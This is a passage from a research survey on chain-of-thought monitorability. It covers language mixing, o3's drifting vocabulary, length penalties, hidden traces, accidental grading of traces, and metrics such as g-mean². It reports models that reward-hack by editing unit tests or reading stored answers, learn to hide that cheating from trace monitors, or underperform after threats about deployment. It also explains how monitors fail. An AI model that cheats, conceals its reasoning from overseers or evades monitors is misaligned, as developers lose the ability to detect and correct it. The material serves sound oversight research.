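With English prompts, QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in only 0.6% of responses, so nearly all the mixing consists of English in Chinese text. In another model, which the researchers tracked during training, mixing increased with the number of steps. Mixed rollouts also did better than unmixed ones in the same group, so GRPO reinforced them. Contrary to DeepSeek's account, R1-Zero switched in fewer responses than R1 (10.9% against 27.1%). Li and colleagues suspect the discrepancy arose because they always took the most likely token instead of sampling.

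Some of the switches have an obvious use. The English word "undefined" is one token, while its Chinese equivalents take two and are more ambiguous. In other cases the model changed language completely when it was stuck, and usually still didn't find the solution.

To test whether mixing helps, the researchers blocked all English words in responses to Chinese prompts. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points on the 500 problems but rose on fill-in questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Blocking tokens also forces a model away from the text it would normally write, so part of the 5.6-point drop may be unrelated to language. Still, using a small classifier to time the switches raised accuracy by 2.9 points, which suggests that well-placed switches help.

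Correlations between language mixing and success are harder to interpret. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports that mixing significantly lowers reasoning ability. In *x1* (2026), responses with more mixing had a slightly larger net benefit than those with less (0.26% against 0.21% on one benchmark). *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix more on harder tasks, so comparing mixed and unmixed traces partly compares hard and easy problems. It also found that final answers mostly stay in the user's language, as one would expect if training constrains the answer but not the trace.

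Mixing languages in a trace is a mild problem for oversight, since a bilingual reader or a translation program can deal with it. Words that have changed their meaning are harder to deal with.

### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's o3 wrote some of the strangest published traces, and it is hard to see a line of reasoning in them. One that 1a3orn quotes includes the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade", and others repeat "disclaim" or "vantage" more than ten times.

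OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a less conspicuous change. The researchers studied part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, and looked for passages about how a task might be graded or overseen. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common during training, and they increasingly referred to graders or overseers outside the story of the task. The researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this. A reader immediately notices that "illusions marinade" is odd, but a sentence about a scoreboard looks normal, and a search for "grader" would miss it.

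The name "Redwood" changed in a similar way. METR observed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly named Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as the source of an evaluation. OpenAI's researchers are not sure that this was a mistake, because the model seemed to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or evaluation. In five of OpenAI's alignment tests, o3 mentioned Redwood more often than it mentioned OpenAI.

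Researchers disagree about whether such drift is the normal result of outcome rewards. In the discussion of the LessWrong essay *The Unintelligibility Is Ours*, one participant who had worked on the analysis of o3 argued that outcome rewards normally produce it unless developers intervene. They attributed the shifts in meaning to o3's training for capability, and the long repetitions almost entirely to later safety training, which included fine-tuning on traces. If that is right, deleting the repetitions would be a poor test of whether the shifted words help the model reason.

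Others in the discussion replied that no other company's models, including models more capable than o3, write anything as strange, which points to a flaw in one training process. But outsiders rarely know whether those companies trained their models to write readable traces, as Anthropic did for some of its models. The participants also cited the system card of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of its reasoning tokens, about 34 times the share for GPT-5. The foreign words often fit the meaning of the surrounding English sentence and were more frequent where the model was stuck in a loop.

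Settling the question would require large models whose developers put no pressure on the trace and published their training methods. R1-Zero comes close. DeepSeek found R1-Zero's traces hard to read, though one participant considered them much more legible than o3's. Drift is clearly possible, but o3 may be an extreme case.

### Training for shorter traces

Long traces are slow and expensive, so developers have a commercial reason to shorten them. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to shorten traces on three open models with 4 to 8 billion weights, using 2,223 competition mathematics problems.

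| Method | How length affects the reward |
|---|---|
| ThinkPrune | Software cuts each rollout off at a fixed limit, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. Shorter rollouts are under no pressure. |
| L1 | The prompt states a target length, and the reward falls with the distance from it in either direction. |
| Group length penalty (GLP) | Correct rollouts gain or lose according to their length relative to others for the same problem. Wrong ones can lose but never gain. |

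GLP calculates its adjustment as

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

and multiplies it by a fixed weight. Three correct rollouts of 400, 600 and 1,200 tokens would get 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. The pressure never ends, because some rollout is always the longest in its group.

The researchers tested L1 at three target lengths, which made 15 combinations of model and setting. They measured faithfulness with the predictive test of Mayne and colleagues, in which a second model uses the trace to predict the first model's answer to a similar case. The gain from reading the trace fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. L1 shortened Olmo3-7B's traces by about 70%, and the gain fell from 38.4% to around 21%. But ThinkPrune shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 42% without reducing the gain, and GLP shortened them by 65% while the gain rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

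Most of the loss came from answers becoming less predictable, not from missing text. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for 1% of the others, and its traces named glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1 at the middle target length, it predicted diabetes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose and a quarter for those with normal glucose. The traces still presented glucose as the main factor, but the answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and no trace can help a reader predict an answer that changes at random. Some traces also became less informative. For pairs of cases in which the model's answer changed, reading the trace became 3 to 8 points less helpful in 10 of the 15 combinations.

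Lewis-Lim and colleagues also planted cues, as in the hint experiments, and had another model judge from the trace alone whether a cue had changed the answer. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if this monitor correctly identifies both the answers that the cue changed and those it didn't. When the cue was the user's opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even with traces up to 70% shorter. When the cue was a misleading remark in a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favour option A, the drop was usually 0.1 or less, but it exceeded 0.2 for all three models at L1's lowest target, 512 tokens.

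The size of the loss depended more on how much training had compressed a model's traces than on their final length. Some heavily shortened traces left the remark out. Others mentioned it but presented it as agreeing with a clinical argument, and the share of such traces rose from 11% to 37% in Qwen3-4B. These traces are readable but mislead the reader about what decided the answer.

The experiments do not cover agents that work on long tasks. Every reader was a language model, so the experiments also do not show how well people could follow the shorter text. A length penalty can also affect legibility in unexpected ways. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained with a penalty on word count learned to avoid it by reasoning in Chinese, presumably because a simple program counts words by the spaces between them, and Chinese has none.

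### Astra's compressed style

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined how legible GPT-6 Astra's reasoning traces were before the model's release. OpenAI published the findings in Astra's system card. Astra's traces are more compressed than those of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, though even GPT-5.5 could be terse. One GPT-5.5 trace in the system card begins "We need answer multiple choice."

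AISI could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, but found unclear phrases more often than before. It expects that a reader who knew the context, such as the classification levels in OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, would understand some of these phrases but not all. The ones that depend on context are more like a specialist's notes than like o3's "illusions".

The analysis covered only single exchanges. AISI has preliminary evidence that Astra may write less legibly in the later turns of a longer task, when an overseer would probably most want to read its reasoning. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said it was too early to tell whether the findings on Astra represent a trend, according to The Stack.

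### Who can read the raw text

Most people who use a commercial reasoning model never see its trace. According to the newsletter ByteByteGo, most major providers withhold the full text and show a separately generated summary instead. The customer's software receives the trace only in encrypted form.

When OpenAI released o1, it gave its reasons for hiding traces. *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) lists the general arguments that full disclosure helps users find errors and gives them grounds for trust, but also exposes intellectual property, can assist misuse and costs money to provide. Competitors could also train their own models on disclosed traces, a practice called distillation. Hiding traces does not fully prevent this, since *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed in August 2026 that outsiders could recover hidden traces from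 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

A summary is a poor basis for judging a trace's legibility, because the model that wrote the summary may have turned clipped or garbled text into tidy prose. The summary may also omit a sentence that mentioned a hint or a doubt, and a customer who sees only the summary cannot tell whether the reasoning model never wrote that sentence or the summarizing model dropped it.

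In AISI's tests of Astra, OpenAI's customer interface did not consistently provide reasoning summaries, and up to 80% were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. AISI had intended to monitor summarised reasoning in its cyber evaluations, and warned that gaps this large could undermine this monitoring if they persist in ordinary use.

Access to the raw text depends on the model and the reader. Anyone can run an open model such as R1, Qwen3 or GPT-OSS and read its full reasoning trace. The programmer Armin Ronacher notes that GPT-OSS marks its reasoning with special tokens but writes it as ordinary text, in a style he finds funny. Developers can read the traces of their own closed models, and OpenAI uses automated monitors internally to check its models' traces.

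Outside evaluators depend on each developer for access to reasoning traces. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* quotes raw traces from GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it did not have full access to their reasoning.

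## What happens when training scores the trace itself

When developers find cheating in a model's traces, an obvious remedy is to lower the reward of every rollout whose trace mentions it. Unlike a process reward model's score, this penalty does not depend on whether the steps are correct.

### The incentive to leave things out

Suppose a coding model earns 1 point for passing a test and loses 1 point if it writes in its trace that it is cheating. Honest work passes the test 30% of the time, and cheating always passes.

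| Behaviour | Average points from the test | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheating that the trace admits | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cheating that the trace does not mention | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the penalty, honest work earns more reward than admitted cheating, as the developer intended. But unmentioned cheating earns more than either, so in the long run the model still cheats but stops admitting it.

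The penalty can still seem to work at first. Suppose the model initially writes about every cheat, and a group of ten rollouts contains five honest attempts and five admitted cheats. The average reward is 0.15, so training favours honest work. Later, one of the five cheats goes unmentioned. The group average rises to 0.25, which gives the unmentioned cheat an advantage of 0.75 and the honest attempts an average advantage of only 0.05.

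A penalty based on the code would not have this side effect. If a check of the code caught a share d of cheats and deducted a point for each one caught, cheating would earn 1 − d on average, whatever the trace contained. Honest work would earn more once d exceeded 0.7. Developers are tempted to use the trace because cheating is often much easier to spot there.

### OpenAI's experiment

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed how useful traces are for catching cheating and what happens when training penalises traces. While OpenAI was training a frontier model, two forms of cheating spread to nearly all of its coding environments. A monitor built on GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of these cases when it could read the frontier model's trace and actions, and 60% when it could read only the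 actions.

For the experiment on penalties, the researchers trained a less advanced model to repair small codebases in which some tests failed. The model earned its reward if all the tests passed. It was instructed not to edit the tests, but the software didn't prevent it. The researchers could detect this kind of cheating without the trace by restoring the original tests and running them again. A second GPT-4o monitor read only the trace.

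Without a penalty, the model cheated more and more as training went on and wrote about it openly in its traces. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. The researchers then changed the reward so that a rollout had to pass the tests without triggering the monitor. Throughout training, the penalised model produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and its traces no longer said so. The monitor's detection rate fell almost to zero, so a developer relying only on the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped.

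The same monitor was more useful as a filter. The researchers let each model try a task up to 32 times and kept the first attempt that the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised model solved more tasks honestly under this filter than the unpenalised one and cheated no more often. After about a quarter of the training, cheating rose quickly among the penalised model's accepted attempts but stayed low among the unpenalised model's. The filter's drawback is that midway through training, the unpenalised model often produced no acceptable attempt in 32 tries.

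The cheats in this experiment were simple enough to carry out without written reasoning, and the monitor could not see the edits. Baker and colleagues expect complex cheating to be harder to hide, at least for current models. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights, trained with a monitor penalty, cheated less on programming problems for about 400 training steps, then resumed cheating while its traces misled the monitor.

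### When a trace reward conflicts with the task

Some experiments that rewarded or penalised traces found no such concealment. To explain the difference, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework in 2026 that splits the total reward into two parts, one that depends only on the output and one that depends only on the trace's text. It assumes the trace starts out transparent and predicts, before training, whether the trace reward will change that.

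| Relation between the two rewards | Definition | Example of a trace reward | Predicted effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that scores well cannot describe the computation that earns the output reward | A penalty for mentioning cheating, where cheating passes the tests | Harm |
| Orthogonal | Some text scores well and also describes that computation | A reward for writing in capital letters | None |
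| Aligned | Writing text that scores well makes the model do computation that improves the output | A reward for sound steps | Improvement |

A model that has to write in capitals can still reveal a plan to cheat, for example by writing "I AM GOING TO HACK THE UNIT TESTS". DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language also seems to be orthogonal, because the model can still state such a plan in that language.

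The researchers tested the framework on two tasks, using both ordinary reinforcement learning and a variant that works through the prompt. In one task the model tracked a series of coin flips, and in the other it planted a backdoor, a hidden weakness, in code. A monitor checked the trace for the relevant reasoning. It could no longer find that reasoning reliably when the two rewards conflicted, but orthogonal and aligned rewards did not reduce its reliability. For example, one length penalty on the coin task led the model to use abbreviations that obscured what it was tracking. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to optimise, so some earlier experiments may have seen no concealment because they applied too little optimisation pressure.

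The same trace reward can belong to different classes in different environments. If the developer in the worked case made cheating impossible, honest work would be the only way to pass, and a penalty for mentioning cheating would no longer conflict with the task. To classify a trace reward correctly, a developer therefore has to know which strategies earn the output reward. That is hard when a model finds a way to cheat that nobody anticipated, which is the situation that matters most.

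### Spillover from rewards on the output

Rewarding or penalizing only the output can also change the trace, an effect called spillover. This can happen in two ways. First, the same weights produce both texts, so an update that makes a word rarer in the output can make it rarer in the trace. Second, the output depends on the trace. Suppose the reward penalizes outputs that mention a certain subject. If traces that avoid the subject tend to lead to outputs that avoid it, those rollouts get higher rewards, and training reinforces both the trace and the output.

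*Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* shows spillover from the output to the trace in Qwen3-4B. In one puzzle, the model had to work out which objects activate a detector and give its answer with a short explanation. The researchers penalised the word "detector" only in the explanation, but in some runs the word disappeared from the trace too.

A second set-up was closer to a safety problem. The model could use a computer terminal, where a file contained the answer that the checking program would accept. The researchers had altered that answer so that the model could not succeed honestly, only by reading the file or changing the program. When they penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the output, it almost vanished from the traces as well, although the model still read the stored answer and succeeded as often as before. They also used a language model as a judge to penalise outputs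 that mentioned reading the file, and such mentions became rarer in both output and trace. The success rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty, but a run four times as long recovered at least part of the difference.

The researchers also had one model write the trace and another write the output, which blocks the first route but not the second. This sometimes kept the word "detector" in the trace, but results varied widely between runs. The experiments used toy tasks and a small model, and omitting a word is much less serious than hiding a plan. But developers train every commercial model on how its outputs should look, so the conditions for spillover are always present.

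Traces can also become less informative when the only reward is for the task. Anwar and colleagues trained a model on hard mathematics problems with a faulty checker that accepted any negative number. They trained another to translate theorems into the formal language Lean and rewarded any translation that compiled, even if it was meaningless. In both cases the monitor's accuracy dropped sharply although the reward did not depend on the trace, and adding a monitor penalty made the drop larger.

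### Traces graded by accident

OpenAI has a policy against grading traces during reinforcement learning. In 2026 it disclosed that a new automated system had found violations in the training of models it had already released. Language models that graded rollouts had received the traces as input. The error touched GPT-5.4 Thinking, the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, and every Instant model from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not the newer GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which examined OpenAI's analysis.

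OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Seeing the trace did not measurably change the graders' rewards. The models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. In separate experiments, it tested how much grading it takes to change a trace. All but one of these experiments exposed more rollouts to such grading than the training of any affected model had.

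Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, or 1.5 of every 100,000 rollouts overall, and the grader penalized it each time. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while its average monitorability score stayed the same, and OpenAI would lose the clearest evidence that something was wrong. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed such statements. But frontier training is so large that even a tiny share of it may exceed all the reinforcement learning in most published experiments.

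Anthropic has reported similar errors. In April 2026, it disclosed in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had given reward code access to the traces in about 8% of that model's reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected only graphical-interface tasks, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic later reported that the share for Claude Opus 4.7 was 7.8%. Earlier, in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

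Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In a test where a model must complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long traces, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. Greater capability alone might explain this increase. Paraphrasing Mythos Preview's mathematical reasoning did not hurt its performance, and Lanham and colleagues also found no harm from paraphrasing in their earlier tests for hidden information.

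Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that this was not the first such incident. An earlier, separate error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's traces had also been open to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this. Redwood also praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later found its own cases.

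Redwood suggests that someone could have caught the larger error by reading 100 random examples of what the reward function received. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 examples include at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or 99.98%. For an error that affects 0.01% of episodes, the chance is about 1%. A developer can also test for exposure automatically by changing only the trace and checking whether the reward changes.

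These accidents may matter less than ordinary training. In the critique, Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because of spillover rather than the errors. Models can also inherit habits, because Anthropic trains new models early on with transcripts from older ones, and that chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces.

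### Rewarding traces for being informative

If ordinary training can make traces less informative, developers might use another reward to counteract this. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* describes adding a bonus to the outcome reward when the trace is enough for another model to verify the answer, or when the answer depends on it. Anwar and colleagues instead reward conditional mutual information. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the output, the quantity is

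I(A; C | P)

It measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt. The software estimates it from the group of n rollouts that GRPO samples anyway. For a rollout with prompt p, trace cᵢ and output aᵢ, the reward is

rᵢ = (1/|aᵢ|) × [ log π(aᵢ | p, cᵢ) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(aᵢ | p, cₖ) ) ]

where |aᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens and the sum runs over all traces in the group, including the rollout's own. Suppose there are four rollouts, and a one-token output has probability 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output is equally likely after every trace, the reward is zero.

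In the worked example, a cheating model now gets a larger bonus if its trace describes the shortcut, because that trace makes the cheating program much more probable. A trace that describes honest work does little to raise the program's probability, so hidden cheating gets a small bonus at best. The method needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour.

However, a trace can be informative without telling an overseer anything useful. Let Y be the property the overseer cares about, such as whether a program cheats. Because Y depends on the output, the mutual information has two parts:

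I(A; C | P) = I(Y; C | P) + I(A; C | P, Y)

Only the first part helps to detect cheating. A trace could raise the second part by listing the variable names that the program will use. Even the first part is useless if the trace encodes the information in a way that the monitor cannot read.

Adding this third reward to the task reward and monitor penalty kept the monitor accurate. The programming model stopped cheating, and the mathematics model never began to. On the Lean task, cheating became less common but did not stop. The traces also covered more of the steps behind the output, with coverage on the programming task rising from 1.7 to 2.6 out of 4. Legibility was close to 4 with every reward, including those that had produced misleading traces.

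The obvious way to game this reward is to copy the answer into the trace. To test whether a model would do this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B with a prompt that described the estimator and how to exploit it. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 26.0%, but the estimated mutual information rose only slightly. Copying the answer adds little to the estimate when the other traces in the group make that answer just as probable.

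### Repairing degraded traces

In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues trained on the objective in a separate stage after other training, with no task reward. They added a cap on the reward for the most informative quarter of traces, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also limited how far the model may change the outputs that follow from a given trace. Without that limit, a model could give familiar words new private meanings and still score well.

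They tried this on three models whose traces had been degraded by other training. In the table, a cheating program passes the tests the model can see but fails a hidden one.

| What had degraded the traces | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces | Combined score for coverage and legibility on GPQA Diamond down from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 | 56% of the loss recovered, with 80% of the token savings kept |
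| Training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pass visible tests and evade a monitor | 86.3% of programs cheat and 11.2% are correct; the monitor catches 1.4% of cheats | 26.6% cheat and 48.6% are correct; the monitor catches 37.4% |
| Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-120B on documents about hiding product defects from customers and about a monitor that looks for this | The model denies 55.6% of defects; the monitor catches 39.5% of the denials | It denies 24.5%; the monitor catches 93.1% |

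Longer traces do not explain the results for the second model. A control rewarded for length alone wrote equally long traces, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheats. False alarms stayed rare, rising from 2.9% before the repair to 3.9% after it.

The paper's summary that the method recovers "most or all" of what was lost is too generous. The first model regained 42% of the loss on MMLU-Pro and 24% on the AIME, and the monitor still missed over 60% of the second model's remaining cheats. Much of the second model's improvement also came from a welcome change in its behaviour, rather than from revealing what it would have done anyway. When the researchers combined traces and programs from before and after the repair, they found that the model mainly wrote different traces, of a kind it had already tended to follow with correct code before the repair.

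The method also helped a model that nobody had deliberately degraded, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. It made the model's unsafe answers easier to predict from partial traces on three safety benchmarks, although the traces became slightly shorter. On HarmBench, one of the three, a monitor's average accuracy on safe and unsafe answers rose from 63.8% to 74.6%.

### Training models to name an influence

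Mutual information treats everything about the output as equally worth knowing. In October 2026, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) took a more targeted approach in *Learning to Be Monitored*. They built pairs of prompts that differ in one intervention, such as an added medical finding, a suggested answer, pressure to answer wrongly or an incentive to deceive. They then trained models in three ways to describe what role the intervention played:

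- In supervised fine-tuning, a copy of the model received extra guidance to explain the intervention's role, and the model learned from the resulting traces without seeing that guidance.
- In on-policy self-distillation, the model wrote its own traces, and a copy with the extra guidance supplied the target probabilities for each token.
- In reinforcement learning, one judgement covered the answer and another covered the trace, and the reward depended on whether they matched.

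| | Trace attributes the answer to the intervention | Trace does not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is the one the intervention favours | +4 | −2 |
| Answer is not | −2 | 0 |

Fu and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 24 billion weights on twelve tasks, using three different monitors. Their score combines the monitor's detection rate with its ability to avoid false alarms. Some answers would have been the same without the intervention, so they calculated the score under both the most and the least favourable assumptions about these cases. The average score across tasks rose in all 27 combinations of method, model and monitor under the most favourable assumption, and in 26 under the least favourable. The gains ranged from almost nothing for Qwen3.5-9B to 30.5 points for Mistral Small 3.2 after reinforcement learning. Scores on some individual tasks fell considerably.

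In the reward table for the reinforcement learning version, a model that deceives and admits it in the trace receives 4, while a model that ignores the incentive and answers honestly receives 0. This reverses the incentive to hide cheating but gives open cheating the highest reward. A developer would have to add a reward that discourages the cheating itself, which could bring back the original conflict.

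Like the faithfulness training of Hase and Potts, the approach also requires the developer to decide in advance what kinds of influence the trace should disclose. Fu and colleagues tested models on tasks of the same general kind as the training tasks, and did not test models instructed to evade the monitor. Mutual information does not require the developer to list influences in advance, but it does not ensure that the trace will include the one an overseer cares about.

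### Whether to score traces at all

The main argument for never scoring traces is that failures are hard to notice. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop training before concealment begins and keep the early gain. Without one, the monitor can't distinguish a model that has stopped cheating from one that has only stopped mentioning it. They therefore suggest leaving traces unrestricted and accepting a "monitorability tax" of somewhat weaker or more expensive models. An admission in an unscored trace is also better evidence, because the model wasn't trained by any reward to include or omit it.

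The case for scoring traces is that training shapes them even when they are unscored. Spillover, imitation of older models and task rewards all affect them, and in the mathematics and Lean experiments, training on a task reward alone produced traces that misled a monitor. Redwood Research thinks it is a mistake to focus too much on preventing training on traces, because that may not be enough to keep them reliable. If traces become less reliable anyway, a reward that counteracts this could be worth its risks.

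Specifying the type of reward resolves part of the disagreement. A penalty for admitting misbehaviour gives a model an incentive to hide any misbehaviour that increases its reward, and the evidence against such penalties is strong enough that developers should avoid them. A mutual-information reward doesn't target any particular statement for removal, and it doesn't rely on a monitor that a model could learn to fool. Training would still shape the disclosures that an overseer reads, so the objection about evidence applies to this reward too, though less strongly.

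Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts at evasion, and extending the method to agents that take many steps would be expensive. Relying on it for a frontier model would be premature. A developer who tries it should keep some monitors out of training and check the results in environments where cheating can be detected without the trace, as Baker and colleagues did by undoing the edits to the tests.

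## Monitorability, and how it changes as training grows

A developer who leaves traces unscored still has to find out whether an overseer can learn anything useful from them. Monitorability is how well an observer can identify particular properties of a model's behaviour from what the observer can see. The observer is usually a monitor that reads the trace, the actions or both. The property might be whether the model cheated on a test, or whether a user's hint changed its answer.

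Monitorability depends on the model, the monitor and the property being monitored together. Guan, Wang and colleagues imagine a faithful trace in French and a monitor that knows no French (*Monitoring Monitorability*, OpenAI, December 2025). The trace contains everything the monitor needs, but the monitor can't use it. Anwar and colleagues make a similar point with information theory. A trace has to carry information about the output to be monitorable, but that isn't sufficient, because the monitor may fail to extract it.

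An unfaithful trace can still be good enough for monitoring. If a trace falsely attributes 8 × 2 to a dream, a monitor can still detect that the numbers didn't come from the problem. A trace can also be legible but useless for a particular purpose, as the interview trace was for detecting the influence of the applicant's name.

### Necessity and propensity

The 2025 joint position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* gives two reasons to expect traces to reveal misbehaviour. Some tasks are too hard for a model to complete without writing out its reasoning, which the paper calls the necessity to think out loud. Models also tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which the paper calls a propensity. For example, a model would probably need to write down a plan to hide a flaw across a large codebase. It could delete a failing test without writing anything, but it may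 mention the deletion anyway.

The argument from necessity rests on three claims. First, a long enough chain of dependent computation has to pass through the trace. Second, people can by default understand what is written there. The paper calls these two claims together the "externalized reasoning property". Third, the worst harms, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer unnoticed, require long planning. If all three claims hold, some of the plan will appear in text that a monitor can read.

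The paper acknowledges that all three steps are open to doubt. The trace might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning a task requires, as the diagnostic traces in Bürger and colleagues' experiments left out the patient's sex. It is also unclear whether the most serious harms need difficult reasoning. An agent that already controls a payment system could do a lot of damage with one command. Propensity covers some of these easier cases, but a model that knows about the monitor may override it, as may training that penalises length. A clean trace is therefore weak evidence of safety on any task the model could have done without a trace.

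The paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards and use them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for instance, a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model.

### How OpenAI measures it

To score a monitor, researchers have to know the right answer, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a hint influenced the model. Guan and colleagues get around this with three kinds of test. The tests cover 24 environments, according to *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, the OpenAI post that accompanied the paper.

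| Kind of test | How the researchers know the truth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change the prompt and compare behaviour with and without the change | The prompt warns the model that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced cybersecurity knowledge, and the model starts to give wrong answers |
| Process | They choose problems that have only a few known routes to the solution | A correct answer requires one of a few theorems, and the monitor looks for the theorem in the trace |
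| Outcome property | They build a task in which the result itself reveals the property | The coding task is impossible, so a model that passes the tests must have subverted them |

The intervention tests are the hardest to interpret. When a model gives a wrong answer after the cybersecurity warning, it may have failed on purpose or made a mistake, and a single rollout can't show which. The researchers therefore compare many rollouts from each version of the prompt. They also tell the monitor every time that the model received the warning, even for the half of the comparison where it didn't, so that the monitor's instructions don't reveal which version was used. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the datasets, along with a filter that makes these estimates less sensitive to random variation.

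The score for each test combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. Then

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and correctly clears 80% of honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it clears nothing, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. (The name comes from the geometric mean of the two rates, which the researchers square to penalise failures more.)

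They chose g-mean² because models misbehave at different rates, and many common measures change with that rate. Suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of the rollouts that involve cheating and 99% of those that don't. If 5,000 of 10,000 rollouts involve cheating, the monitor's F1 score, a standard measure for classifiers, is 0.99. If only 100 do, its F1 falls to 0.66, although the monitor is no less accurate. Its g-mean² is 0.98 in both cases.

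That stability is useful for comparing models, but it hides the share of flags that are wrong, which a developer has to know. In the second case the monitor catches 99 cheats and also raises 99 false alarms, so half of its flags are wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a flag. The position paper notes that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if the model can easily try again.

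### Trace length, model size and reinforcement learning

Guan and colleagues varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes, and found that longer traces were generally more monitorable. A monitor that read only the trace did much better than one that read only tool calls and final answers, and a monitor that read everything usually did best. Monitorability was quite low when traces were short or the monitor saw only actions.

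Given these results, developers can often replace a large model at low effort with a smaller model at high effort, which gives about the same capability and makes the system easier to monitor. The smaller model has to write more, so total computation goes up. The researchers call this extra computation a "monitorability tax", a term Baker and colleagues also used for the downside of leaving traces unrestricted. Asking the model follow-up questions and showing the monitor the resulting trace also improved monitoring in many environments.

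Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even in OpenAI's largest runs at the time. The tests could detect a decline, since they did so when the researchers deliberately rewarded models for uninformative traces. But the runs came from one company and one period, and they do not show how longer training or different tasks would affect monitorability.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* studied how the choice of training tasks affects monitorability. Its title refers to earlier reports that monitorability rises in the early stages of RLVR although training does not reward it. The researchers used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, on different kinds of data. They measured g-mean², mainly with planted hints. The table averages the changes over both models.

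| Training data | Largest gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
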